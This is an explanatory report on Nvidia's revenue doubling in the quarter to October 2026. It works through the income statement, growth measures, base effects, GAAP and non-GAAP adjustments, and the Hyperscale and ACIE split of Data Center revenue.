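# Nvidia's revenue doubling in the year to November 2026

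## What Nvidia reported in November 2026

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs computer chips and sells more of them for artificial intelligence (AI) than any other firm. On 17 November 2026 it reported revenue of $115.844 billion for the three months that ended on 25 October. Revenue had been $57.006 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and $96.221 billion in the previous quarter, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Quarterly revenue therefore rose 103% over the year and 20% over the quarter, and passed $100 billion for the first time.

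Analysts had expected about $109.1 billion, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Nvidia's shares, which had fallen for a week, rose more than 4% in late trading. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and led it for 33 years, resigned as chief executive on 12 November, according to the Japanese news report *エヌビディア8〜10月期、売上高2倍の1158億ドル フアン氏辞任後初の決算* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, presented the results as interim chief executive. The quarter had closed 18 days before Huang resigned, so its sales can't show how customers or suppliers will respond to his departure.

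### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from products built around the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that carries out the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Nvidia first sold GPUs for drawing the images in video games, but they also suit AI, because training and running a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. A single GPU is far too small for a leading AI model, so Nvidia also sells the switches, cables and network chips that let many GPUs work on one job. It increasingly sells whole racks, which are cabinets with GPUs, general-purpose processors (CPUs) and networking joined together. The newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and first shipped in volume during this quarter. Products for data centers brought in about 93% of revenue, and the rest came from chips for PCs, workstations, cars and robots.

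Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies make them. The most important is TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which produces the GPUs. SK hynix and others supply the memory, and other firms make substrates (the small boards on which chips sit) and package and test the finished parts. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which reprints Nvidia's announcement, lists Ibiden, Unimicron, Amkor and Samsung Electro-Mechanics among the suppliers that plan to expand with Nvidia. On the call with analysts, Kress said Nvidia is trying to increase capacity fastest in wafers, substrates and advanced packaging, as 张 (2026) reports in *回应黄仁勋离任原因、给出强劲增长预期*.

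The largest buyers are hyperscalers, the few cloud and internet companies that run data centers on an enormous scale, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable AI models. Labs have mostly rented their computing power, so Nvidia often records a GPU that runs Anthropic's models as a sale to a cloud company. But in the call transcript in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), Kress mentions frontier labs that have started to build their own data centers. Governments and ordinary businesses also buy from Nvidia.

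### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday of January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator. Fiscal 2027 therefore began on 26 January 2026 and runs to 31 January 2027, with 340 of its 371 days in calendar 2026. Its third quarter, which Nvidia calls "Q3 FY27", is the three months to 25 October 2026.

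These labels are easy to confuse. The title of the TechPowerUp page gives the quarter as "Q3 2026", which in Nvidia's numbering is the quarter that ended in October 2025, when revenue was half as large. The title also gives "earnings" of $115.8 billion, although earnings normally means profit, which was $65.3 billion. Naming each quarter by the month in which it ends avoids the confusion over dates. Nvidia reported the October 2026 quarter in November, the previous quarter is the July 2026 quarter, and the one a year earlier is the October 2025 quarter.

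The October 2026 and October 2025 quarters each had 13 weeks, so the 103% increase needs no correction for length. Four 13-week quarters make only 364 days, so Nvidia occasionally adds a week to keep its fiscal year ending in late January. Fiscal 2027 has an extra week, but it falls in the last quarter, which ends in January 2027.

The first three quarters of fiscal 2027 add up to $293.7 billion. Revenue for the whole of fiscal 2026 was $215.9 billion.

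### From revenue to net income

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts one kind of cost after another. The figures below come from Nvidia's results release and are in billions of dollars, except in the last row. Cost of revenue and gross profit are calculated from the other lines, so their growth rates are approximate.

| | October 2026 quarter | October 2025 quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
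| Revenue | 115.8 | 57.0 | +103% |
| Cost of revenue | 29.1 | 15.2 | +92% |
| Gross profit | 86.7 | 41.8 | +107% |
| Operating expenses | 9.2 | 5.8 | +57% |
| Operating income | 77.5 | 36.0 | +115% |
| Net income | 65.3 | 31.9 | +105% |
| Diluted earnings per share | $2.70 | $1.30 | +108% |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of the goods sold in the quarter, mainly what Nvidia pays the companies that make and assemble its chips and racks. Revenue minus this cost is gross profit. Gross margin, which is gross profit as a share of revenue, was 74.8%, up from 73.4% a year earlier.

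Operating expenses are the costs of running the company that are not tied to a particular product. For Nvidia, this mostly means engineers. In the July 2026 quarter, for which Nvidia (2026) published the full statement, the company spent $8.4 billion on operating expenses, with $7.1 billion going to research and development and $1.4 billion to sales and administration (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). Operating income, the profit from selling chips and systems, is gross profit minus operating expenses.

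Operating income grew faster than revenue. Out of every $100 of revenue in the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia spent about $25.20 on the goods themselves and $7.90 on operating expenses, which left $66.90 in operating income. A year earlier it spent $26.60 and $10.20, which left $63.20. Lower operating expenses per $100 of revenue accounted for $2.30 of the $3.70 gain. Those expenses rose by only 57% while revenue doubled, because designing a chip costs roughly the same however many copies Nvidia sells.

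Net income, the profit that belongs to shareholders, is operating income plus "other income", minus tax. Other income covers interest and the gains or losses on Nvidia's investments. In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia had operating income of $63.7 billion and other income of $7.8 billion, for a total of $71.5 billion before tax. After $11.8 billion in tax, net income was $59.7 billion.

Diluted earnings per share is net income divided by the number of shares, including those employees are likely to receive under existing stock awards. It grew slightly faster than net income because Nvidia has been buying back its shares, so each remaining share has a claim on a little more of the profit.

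### GAAP and non-GAAP figures

Nvidia publishes most lines of the statement in two versions, GAAP and non-GAAP. GAAP stands for generally accepted accounting principles, the standard rules for companies listed in the United States, and all the figures in the table above follow them. For the non-GAAP version, Nvidia removes acquisition-related costs, gains and losses on its shares in other companies, a few smaller items, and the tax on all of these. Other companies may adjust for different things, so non-GAAP profits are not necessarily comparable between companies.

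Nvidia's GAAP and adjusted results differed little in the October 2026 quarter. Gross margin was 74.8% under GAAP and 74.9% adjusted, operating income was $77.5 billion and $77.9 billion, and earnings per share were $2.70 and $2.68.

Nvidia's non-GAAP figures are harder to compare over time because the company changed its definition. Until January 2026 they also left out stock-based compensation, the shares employees receive as part of their pay. This pay uses no cash, but it is a cost to existing shareholders because it shrinks their stake in the company. Nvidia announced with its fiscal 2026 results that it would count stock-based pay from the April 2026 quarter onwards. Operating income for fiscal 2026 was $130.4 billion under GAAP and $137.3 billion on the old non-GAAP basis, a difference of $6.9 billion. In the July 2026 quarter, on the new basis, the two measures were only $0.2 billion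 apart. Stock-based pay in that quarter was $2.0 billion, so the old method would have given a non-GAAP operating income of about $66 billion instead of $64 billion.

Nvidia has recalculated its earlier non-GAAP figures to match, and an accurate growth rate has to use these restated figures. Restated non-GAAP earnings per share for the October 2025 quarter are $1.27, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋辞职后首份财报，英伟达第三财季净利润增长105%* (2026), so the rise to $2.68 is 111%. Using a figure published before the change makes growth look slower than it was, because that figure doesn't deduct stock compensation. Some news coverage still uses the old definition. Wheatley describes the $2.68 as earnings before costs such as stock compensation, but Nvidia had already deducted that compensation, as Blackwood correctly reports.

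### Why net income is a poor gauge of sales

Nvidia's operating income rose 22% between the July and October 2026 quarters, but its net income rose only 9%. The gap comes almost entirely from Nvidia's investments, not from a slowdown in the business or from costs cutting into profit.

Nvidia owns stakes in other companies, including OpenAI. At the end of July 2026, its balance sheet held $42.8 billion of listed shares and $51.2 billion of securities with no public market, together more than two and a half times as much as in January. Under GAAP, a change in the price of listed shares counts as income or loss in the quarter it happens, even if Nvidia sells none of the shares. A 10% fall in the value of the listed holdings would reduce pre-tax profit by about $4.3 billion, even if Nvidia shipped just as many GPUs.

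Nvidia made very large gains in the first half of fiscal 2027 (figures below, in billions of dollars). The October gain is an estimate.

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating income | Gains on shareholdings, before tax | Net income (GAAP) | Net income (non-GAAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 53.5 | 15.9 | 58.3 | 45.5 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 59.7 | 54.0 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 77.5 | roughly 1 | 65.3 | 64.9 |

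In the April quarter, net income was higher than operating income because the gains exceeded the tax bill of about $11.6 billion.

The October estimate of investment gains is based on the difference between GAAP and non-GAAP net income. 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)Q3营收同比翻倍至1158亿美元 数据中心业务收入同比增长110% 盘后股价一度涨超2%* (2026) gives $65.287 billion under GAAP and $64.870 billion on the non-GAAP basis. The adjustments lowered net income by only $0.4 billion, compared with $5.7 billion in July and $12.8 billion in April. Before tax, that is about $0.5 billion. Excluding acquisition costs and similar items added roughly $0.4 billion to non-GAAP operating income, so the investment gains that Nvidia removed must have been around $0.9 billion. The inputs are rounded and the tax rate on the adjustments is a guess, so the true figure could easily be a few hundred million dollars higher or lower. It is also a net figure,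 and may conceal losses on some holdings. DoNews' *离开黄仁勋的第一周，英伟达单季狂揽1158亿美元* treats a write-down on investments as one of two warning signs in the quarter's results.

The gains shrank by about $7 billion from one quarter to the next, which held back net income while the chip business was growing quickly. Non-GAAP net income, which excludes the gains, rose 20% over the quarter, in line with revenue.

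The distortion is smaller in the year-on-year comparison because the October 2025 quarter included only modest gains. GAAP net income rose 105% and non-GAAP net income 109%. Both grew more slowly than operating income. In the non-GAAP figures, the difference must come from interest and tax, the only items between operating income and net income.

Net income is an even less reliable measure of how profitable the sales were. It fell from 71% of revenue in the April 2026 quarter to 62% in July and 56% in October, while operating income rose slightly, from 65.6% of revenue to 66.2% and then 66.9%.

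## How fast revenue grew, compared with earlier quarters

Nvidia's revenue rose 103% over the year. The company had never added so many dollars of revenue in a quarter or in a year, but in percentage terms it grew more than twice as fast in early 2024.

### Four measures of growth

Year-on-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter of the previous year. Revenue of $115.844 billion was 103.2% higher than the $57.006 billion of the October 2025 quarter. Both quarters cover the same months, so seasonal patterns largely cancel out. Some of Nvidia's business is still seasonal. Gaming revenue fell 13% between the October 2025 and January 2026 quarters, after the holiday season, although Nvidia reported that it was 47% higher than a year earlier. Year-on-year growth can be slow to reflect a change of pace because it covers twelve months.

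Sequential growth compares a quarter with the one just before it. Revenue in the October 2026 quarter was 20.4% higher than the $96.221 billion of the July quarter. Sequential growth is the most up-to-date measure and also the most erratic. A quarterly rate has to be compounded over four quarters before it is comparable with a yearly one. Growth of 20.4% every quarter would come to 110% a year, and doubling in a year takes about 18.9% a quarter.

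Growth in dollars is simply the new revenue minus the old. It was $58.8 billion over the year and $19.6 billion over the quarter.

Doubling time is how long revenue takes to double at a given growth rate. In quarters, it equals 4 × ln 2 ÷ ln(r), where ln is the natural logarithm and r is revenue divided by revenue a year earlier. Doubling time is four quarters when r is 2 and shorter when r is larger.

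One of these measures can fall while another holds steady. If Nvidia added another $19.6 billion next quarter, its growth in dollars would be unchanged, but its sequential growth would fall from 20.4% to about 17%, because it would be adding the same amount to a larger total. To grow 20.4% again, it would have to add $23.6 billion.

Year-on-year and quarter-on-quarter growth can have opposite signs. For the April 2023 quarter, Nvidia (2023) reported revenue of $7.2 billion, up 19% from the previous quarter but down 13% from a year earlier. Revenue was recovering from a slump in 2022 but had not yet returned to its earlier level.

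### Quarterly revenue since April 2023

The figures below come from Nvidia's quarterly results releases. Every quarter in the table has 13 weeks. The last column shows the dollar increase over the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Year-on-year growth | Sequential growth | Added over the year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 7.2 | −13% | +19% | −1.1 |
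| July 2023 | 13.5 | +101% | +88% | 6.8 |
| October 2023 | 18.1 | +206% | +34% | 12.2 |
| January 2024 | 22.1 | +265% | +22% | 16.1 |
| April 2024 | 26.0 | +262% | +18% | 18.9 |
| July 2024 | 30.0 | +122% | +15% | 16.5 |
| October 2024 | 35.1 | +94% | +17% | 17.0 |
| January 2025 | 39.3 | +78% | +12% | 17.2 |
| April 2025 | 44.1 | +69% | +12% | 18.0 |
| July 2025 | 46.7 | +56% | +6% | 16.7 |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | +62% | +22% | 21.9 |
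| January 2026 | 68.1 | +73% | +20% | 28.8 |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | +85% | +20% | 37.6 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | +106% | +18% | 49.5 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | +103% | +20% | 58.8 |

The growth rates for October 2024, January 2025 and April 2025 are calculated from the revenues. The January 2024 row is an estimate based on the next quarter, when Nvidia reported revenue of $26.0 billion, up 18% from the quarter before. The revenue estimate could be off by about $0.1 billion, and the 265% growth rate by a percentage point or two.

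Revenue rose in each of these quarters, growing about sixteenfold from the first quarter in the table to the last. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) gives the April 2026 quarter as the 14th consecutive quarterly increase, which makes the October 2026 quarter the 16th.

### How four quarters of growth made a doubling

Revenue grew by 19.5% in the January 2026 quarter, 19.8% in April, 17.9% in July and 20.4% in October. These rates multiply:

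57.0 × 1.195 × 1.198 × 1.179 × 1.204 = 115.8

The four quarterly growth rates add up to only 77.6%. The other 26 percentage points or so come from compounding, because each quarter's growth applies to a total that includes earlier growth. Growth of 20.4% was worth $19.6 billion on revenue from the July 2026 quarter, but would have been worth $11.6 billion on revenue from the October 2025 quarter.

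Revenue grew by an average of 19.4% a quarter (the fourth root of 2.032 is 1.194). At that rate it doubles in 3.9 quarters, or about 51 weeks. All four quarterly increases were close to this average, so no single quarter accounts for the doubling. The smallest, in July 2026, was slightly below the 18.9% needed to double in a year, and the other three were slightly above it.

Nvidia's revenue doubled only when a single quarter is compared with the same quarter a year earlier. In the four quarters to October 2026, revenue was $361.8 billion, up 93% from $187.1 billion in the previous four quarters. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, it rose 99% from a year earlier. Both periods include quarters in which year-on-year growth was still below 100%.

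The July 2026 quarter was the first in this upswing in which revenue more than doubled year on year. The three quarters before it grew by 62%, 73% and 85%. Some published accounts date the doubling too early. Kyal (2026) wrote in *Nvidia postQ*, a September research note from S&P Global, that revenue had more than doubled for the fourth consecutive quarter. For that to be true, revenue in the October 2025 quarter would have had to exceed $70.2 billion, twice the figure for October 2024, but Nvidia (2025) reported $57.0 billion. Kyal may have been thinking of the year-on-year growth rate, which rose for the fourth quarter in a row in July 2026.

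Nvidia's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier in each of the two quarters through October 2026. During the first AI boom, it did so for five consecutive quarters, from July 2023 to July 2024.

### The surge of 2023 and early 2024

That first boom began after a slump. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had fallen from $8.3 billion in April 2022 to $5.9 billion in October 2022, and by April 2023 it had only partly recovered. Then companies began buying large numbers of chips for generative AI. Nvidia had forecast revenue of $11 billion for the July 2023 quarter, but revenue reached $13.5 billion, up 88% from the previous quarter (Nvidia, 2023). It rose another 34% in the next quarter, to 206% above its level a year earlier (Nvidia, 2023). Year-on-year growth peaked at about 265% in the January 2024 quarter.

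The 88% jump made the peak much higher. Revenue grew by 19%, 34% and 22% in the other three quarters of the year to January 2024, and those increases alone would not quite have doubled it.

The slump also made the percentages larger. If revenue in January 2023 had still been at its April 2022 level of $8.3 billion, growth in January 2024 would have been about 167% instead of 265%. That is still well above the 103% of October 2026, so the first surge was faster in percentage terms even after allowing for the low starting point.

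Year-on-year growth then fell for six quarters in a row, to 56% in July 2025. Throughout the period from April 2024 to July 2025, quarterly revenue was between $16.5 billion and $18.9 billion higher than a year earlier. Nvidia was adding roughly the same amount each year to a growing base, so the percentage had to fall.

The second surge started in the October 2025 quarter, when revenue rose $10.3 billion from the previous quarter. In NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress described this as record sequential growth of "$10 billion or 22%". It was a record in dollars but not in percent, since revenue had grown 88% in the July 2023 quarter. Every quarter since October 2025 has set another dollar record, with increases of $11.1 billion, $13.5 billion, $14.6 billion and $19.6 billion.

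In the first surge, Nvidia's revenue made one very large jump and then grew by a smaller percentage in almost every quarter that followed. In the second, revenue has grown between 18% and 22% from one quarter to the next for five quarters. A steady percentage adds more dollars each quarter because the base keeps growing.

In dollars, the second surge is much larger. Quarterly revenue rose by $16.1 billion in the year to January 2024 and by $58.8 billion in the year to October 2026, 3.7 times as much. Between the July and October 2026 quarters, it rose by $19.6 billion, which is more than Nvidia's entire revenue in the October 2023 quarter and more than any year-on-year rise in quarterly revenue before the October 2025 quarter.

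The scale of a chart also affects which period seems to have grown fastest. On an ordinary vertical axis, where equal distances mean equal dollars, the 2023 surge looks gentle next to the much steeper rise that followed. A logarithmic axis, where equal distances mean equal percentage changes, shows 2023 as the steepest part of the line and the last five quarters as almost straight.

Quarterly revenue doubled from $7.1 billion to $14.3 billion in about 1.2 quarters during 2023. It doubled again to $28.5 billion over the next 3.5 quarters, and to $57.0 billion over the 5.4 quarters after that. The latest doubling, to $114.0 billion, took 3.9 quarters, which was faster than the one before it and slightly slower than the one that ended in mid-2024. These times are approximate because they assume a steady percentage growth rate between one quarter's figure and the next.

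### Why year-on-year growth slipped while sequential growth rose

Between the July and October quarters of 2026, year-on-year growth fell from 106% to 103%, while sequential growth rose from 18% to 20%. The two rates moved in opposite directions because of a base effect, a change in a growth rate caused by the earlier figure in the comparison.

Year-on-year growth combines the last four sequential steps. When a new quarter arrives, its step enters the calculation and the step from a year earlier drops out. This gives an exact rule:

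new yearly ratio = old yearly ratio × (step that enters ÷ step that drops out)

Revenue grew 20.4% in the October 2026 quarter, faster than in the previous quarter but slower than the 22.0% of the same quarter a year earlier. Year-on-year growth therefore fell from 106% in the July quarter to 103% in the October quarter. July revenue was 2.059 times its level a year earlier, and multiplying that by 1.204 and dividing by 1.220 gives 2.032 for October.

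The July 2025 quarter had also been unusually weak, which pushed up the 106% growth in July 2026. Sequential growth was only 6%, the lowest in the table. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold no H20 chips to customers based in China that quarter. It had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. If revenue had instead grown 12%, as it had in each of the two quarters before, it would have been $49.3 billion, and year-on-year growth in July 2026 would have been 95%. With the October figures unchanged, year-on-year growth would then have risen from 85% in April 2026 to 95% in July and 103% in October, instead of appearing to slow after July.

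A much stronger base effect occurred in 2024. Year-on-year growth fell from 262% in the April quarter to 122% in the July quarter, according to Nvidia's release *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Second Quarter Fiscal 2025*, reprinted by Nomad76 (2024). Growth from one quarter to the next fell only from 18% to 15%. Nearly all of the fall in the year-on-year rate occurred because the 88% jump in the July 2023 quarter dropped out of the calculation after four quarters.

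Revenue grew 19.5% from the previous quarter in the January 2026 quarter. By the same rule, it has to grow faster than that in the January 2027 quarter for the yearly rate to rise, though that quarter's extra week will help.

### Fastest ever, or slowing down?

People can cite the October 2026 results as evidence either that Nvidia is growing faster than ever or that its growth is slowing. The table below shows the relevant measures. Doubling times are based on growth over the previous year, and the final column gives the fastest growth in any quarter since April 2023.

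| Measure | July 2026 | October 2026 | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-on-year growth | 106% | 103% | 265% (January 2024) |
| Sequential growth | 18% | 20% | 88% (July 2023) |
| Dollars added over the year | $49.5 billion | $58.8 billion | $58.8 billion (October 2026) |
| Dollars added over the quarter | $14.6 billion | $19.6 billion | $19.6 billion (October 2026) |
| Doubling time | 3.8 quarters | 3.9 quarters | 2.1 quarters (January 2024) |

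Nvidia's revenue growth in the October 2026 quarter was its fastest ever only in dollars. The dollar records hold for the company's whole history, since its total quarterly revenue before 2023 was far below $19.6 billion. By percentage, the quarter ranks sixth among the 15 quarters for year-on-year growth and fifth for sequential growth. The phrase "fastest growth ever" may come from a misreading of Nvidia's announcement, which, as reprinted by TechPowerUp, describes "the fastest product ramp in the company's history". That phrase refers to shipments of Vera Rubin, not revenue.

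Year-on-year growth slowed, and the doubling time calculated from it lengthened. Quarter-on-quarter growth and both dollar measures rose. The doubling time calculated from the latest quarter alone shortened from 4.2 quarters in July to 3.7 in October.

Nvidia would have needed only about $1.5 billion more revenue in the October 2026 quarter to keep year-on-year growth at 106%. It was selling almost $1.3 billion a day, so that is slightly more than one day of sales. The rise in sequential growth from 17.9% to 20.4% was also small, worth $2.4 billion or about two days of sales. A few large deliveries just before or just after the end of a quarter could produce either change. The past year is better described as steady growth of slightly less than 20% a quarter.

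Larger changes in sequential growth are more informative. Before the October 2025 results, investors were "bracing for any signs of slowing growth", according to Bank of Scotland's *Nvidia ‘delivered the goods and then some’ in bullish Q3 earnings*. They had some reason to, because the year-on-year rate had fallen six times in a row. It then rose only from 56% to 62%, while sequential growth jumped from 6% to 22%. Sequential growth was the clearer sign that a new surge had begun, though nobody could know from one quarter of data that it would last.

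A real slowdown would appear as several quarters of sequential growth well below 19%, which would eventually pull the yearly rate below 100%. Nvidia expects growth to slow to about 75% in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

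## Data Center, Edge Computing and the customers behind them

Of the $58.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia added over the year, $56.4 billion came from data center products and $2.4 billion from everything else. By Nvidia's breakdown of buyers, more than half of the data center increase came from customers other than the largest cloud and internet companies. Nvidia's management cites this as a sign that the company depends less on a handful of buyers, but the longer record only partly supports the claim.

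### Segments and market platforms

Nvidia (2026) lists two reporting segments, Compute & Networking and Graphics, in its 10-Q (quarterly report) for the July 2026 quarter. A reporting segment is a part of a company for which it publishes revenue and profit separately. US accounting rules require segments to match how the company's top decision-maker, at Nvidia the chief executive, reviews the business. Compute & Networking had revenue of $88.3 billion and operating income of $62.7 billion, or 71% of revenue. Graphics had revenue of $7.9 billion and operating income of $3.9 billion, or 49%. Both operating income figures exclude stock-based pay and some central costs.

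Nvidia calls Data Center and Edge Computing "market platforms" rather than segments, and publishes their revenue but not their profit. They roughly match its two official segments, Compute & Networking and Graphics. In the July 2026 quarter, Data Center revenue was $0.7 billion higher than Compute & Networking revenue, even though Compute & Networking also includes products for cars, which belong to Edge Computing. At least $0.7 billion of Data Center revenue must therefore be in the Graphics segment. The 71% margin is a good approximation of Data Center's margin, but not the exact figure.

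### How the categories changed in 2026

Until the January 2026 quarter, Nvidia divided its revenue into five markets: Data Center, Gaming, Professional Visualization (graphics chips for designers' and engineers' workstations), Automotive, and a remainder called OEM and Other. In its results for the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia (2026) replaced these with Data Center and Edge Computing, and divided Data Center into Hyperscale and ACIE.

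Nvidia combined its four smaller markets into Edge Computing. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, compared the eight quarters that Nvidia has reported under both the old and new categories and found that Edge Computing revenue equals the sum of the four. Data Center covers the same business as before, and its revenue for the October 2025 quarter is $51.2 billion in both the original release and the new tables.

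Older growth rates for Data Center therefore remain comparable with new ones, as do those for the other four markets combined, but those four can't be compared individually after January 2026. Nvidia (2025) reported that gaming, by far the largest of the four, brought in $4.3 billion of their $5.8 billion in the October 2025 quarter. Edge Computing has since grown to $8.2 billion, but the total doesn't show whether gaming revenue rose or fell, as the old categories would have. In the July 2026 quarter, Edge Computing revenue rose 27% over the year because of strong workstation sales, while high prices for memory and whole systems held back sales of consumer PCs.

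Hyperscale and ACIE have no older equivalents. Nvidia has published figures for them only back to the April 2024 quarter, so the figures don't cover the surge of 2023.

### Where the $58.8 billion came from

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarizes the 8-K, the filing in which Nvidia gave its results to the US securities regulator on 17 November. It has Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110%, made up of $60.1 billion from Hyperscale and $47.5 billion from ACIE, which was up 195%. Edge Computing revenue rose 42%.

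The year-earlier figures follow from the growth rates. Dividing $107.6 billion by 2.10 gives $51.2 billion for Data Center in the October 2025 quarter, and dividing $47.5 billion by 2.95 gives $16.1 billion for ACIE. That leaves $35.1 billion for Hyperscale. These figures match the table of past quarters that Nvidia published with its July 2026 results, which lists $35.140 billion for Hyperscale and $16.075 billion for ACIE.

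The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and some columns do not sum exactly because of rounding.

| | October 2026 quarter | October 2025 quarter | Growth | Added over the year | Share of Nvidia's increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 107.6 | 51.2 | +110% | 56.4 | 96% |
| of which Hyperscale | 60.1 | 35.1 | +71% | 25.0 | 42% |
| of which ACIE | 47.5 | 16.1 | +195% | 31.4 | 53% |
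| Edge Computing | 8.2 | 5.8 | +42% | 2.4 | 4% |
| Total | 115.8 | 57.0 | +103% | 58.8 | 100% |

Data Center made up 93% of revenue, up from 90% a year earlier. Edge Computing grew 42% and now brings in more than all of Nvidia did in the April 2023 quarter, but it is too small next to Data Center to affect the total much. If Edge Computing had not grown at all, Nvidia's revenue would still have risen 99%.

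ACIE's revenue was less than half of Hyperscale's a year earlier, but it grew by more in dollar terms. ACIE accounted for 56% of Data Center's growth and 53% of the whole company's.

### The company that changed category

Nvidia divides Data Center revenue by type of customer, so the same rack can count as Hyperscale or ACIE depending on who buys it. Hyperscale covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, according to the notes to an earlier Nvidia table. ACIE covers purpose-built AI data centers across other industries and countries. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress described ACIE's buyers as neocloud, industrial and enterprise customers. A neocloud that grows large enough, or starts to run a public cloud, could reasonably be counted in either group.

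In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and revised the earlier quarters to match. Nvidia did not name the company, but the difference between the old and revised tables shows how much it had been buying: $0.3 billion in the July 2025 quarter, $4.8 billion in October, $8.4 billion in January 2026 and $5.2 billion in April. The company accounted for about 12% of Nvidia's revenue in the January quarter.

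In the original figures for the April 2026 quarter, Hyperscale revenue grew 115% over the year and ACIE revenue grew 74%. In the revised figures, they grew 93% and 91%. The revision also lowered ACIE's share of Data Center revenue in that quarter from 50% to 43%.

Mixing the two versions also gives a wrong growth rate for October 2026. Before the move, ACIE revenue for the October 2025 quarter was $20.9 billion. Comparing the new $47.5 billion with that figure gives growth of 128% instead of 195%, because only the old figure includes the company.

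Without the move, ACIE would probably still have supplied more than half of Data Center's growth. If the company were counted in ACIE for both years, ACIE's increase would be $26.6 billion plus whatever the company bought in the October 2026 quarter. Half of Data Center's increase is $28.2 billion, so ACIE would have supplied more than half if the company bought more than $1.6 billion. It had bought three times that much in the April quarter, although its orders have been very uneven.

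The move may also explain an odd result in August. Hyperscale revenue for the July 2026 quarter beat analysts' forecasts by 11.7%, while ACIE revenue missed them by 4.1%, according to S&P Global (2026). Those differences are about $5.1 billion and $1.7 billion. If the analysts were still counting the company in ACIE, and it again bought about $5 billion of Nvidia's products, then under that grouping Hyperscale revenue was in line with the forecasts and ACIE revenue was well above them.

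### Are Nvidia's customers becoming more diverse?

On the August call, Kress responded to worries about an AI bubble by arguing that Nvidia's customer base was diversifying. She said hyperscalers would remain a major source of growth, but ACIE would come to "represent roughly half of our data center business" (Fortune, 2026). She said ACIE's customers include governments, regional neoclouds, businesses and secure data centers with no outside connection. The argument is that a spending cut by one or two hyperscalers would hurt Nvidia less if many other buyers were growing for their own reasons.

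The October 2026 quarter seems to support this, since ACIE grew nearly three times as fast as Hyperscale over the year, though the longer series supports it less. Revenue below is in billions of dollars, and the company that moved is counted in Hyperscale throughout.

| Quarter | Hyperscale | ACIE | ACIE as a share of Data Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% |
| July 2024 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 49% |
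| October 2024 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 49% |
| January 2025 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 44% |
| April 2025 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 43% |
| July 2025 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 41% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 32% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

The year-on-year comparison starts from October 2025, when ACIE's share of Data Center revenue was at its lowest in the table. In the year before that, ACIE revenue rose only 6%, while Hyperscale revenue more than doubled. ACIE has grown faster since then, but over the two years to October 2026 its revenue still grew less than Hyperscale's, 3.1-fold compared with 3.8-fold. ACIE's share is now back to its January 2025 level, which is lower than it was throughout 2024.

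In the latest quarter, Hyperscale revenue grew 23% from the July quarter, while ACIE revenue grew 18%. Hyperscale supplied $11.4 billion of the $18.6 billion that Data Center added. One quarter is not enough to establish a new trend, but ACIE has not yet reached the half that Kress described.

ACIE's growth may also rest on fewer customers than its full name suggests. In the call transcript on 东方财富网, Kress attributes the latest quarterly increase mainly to shipments of Vera Rubin to leading neoclouds, and to frontier labs that have begun to build their own data centers. The same page reports that revenue from governments' AI projects and from "physical AI" (robots, vehicles and similar machines) roughly tripled over the year. That growth does diversify ACIE's customers, but without dollar amounts it is hard to know how much of the $47.5 billion comes from these sources.

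### The buyer and the user

A more basic objection is that Nvidia classifies sales as ACIE based on who pays for the chips, which may not be the company that needs them. Neoclouds' tenants include hyperscalers and frontier labs. If CoreWeave buys a rack and rents it to Microsoft, the sale counts as ACIE, but the same demand from Microsoft would count as Hyperscale if Microsoft bought the rack directly.

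Nvidia acknowledges the overlap in its July 10-Q, where it attributes ACIE's growth to AI start-ups, businesses and governments, "as well as hyperscalers utilizing AI clouds". It gives no figure for the hyperscalers' share. As an illustration, if about $16 billion, or a third of ACIE's October revenue, was for capacity that hyperscalers rent, they would be behind about 71% of Data Center revenue instead of 56%.

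The labs' demand reaches Nvidia by several routes at once. Anthropic gets Nvidia computing power through Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and CoreWeave, among others, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, an analyst note on the April 2026 results. When Anthropic needs more, both Hyperscale and ACIE revenue can rise, so growth that appears to come from two groups of customers may come from one customer. Nvidia also helps finance some neoclouds and labs, which makes those buyers even less independent.

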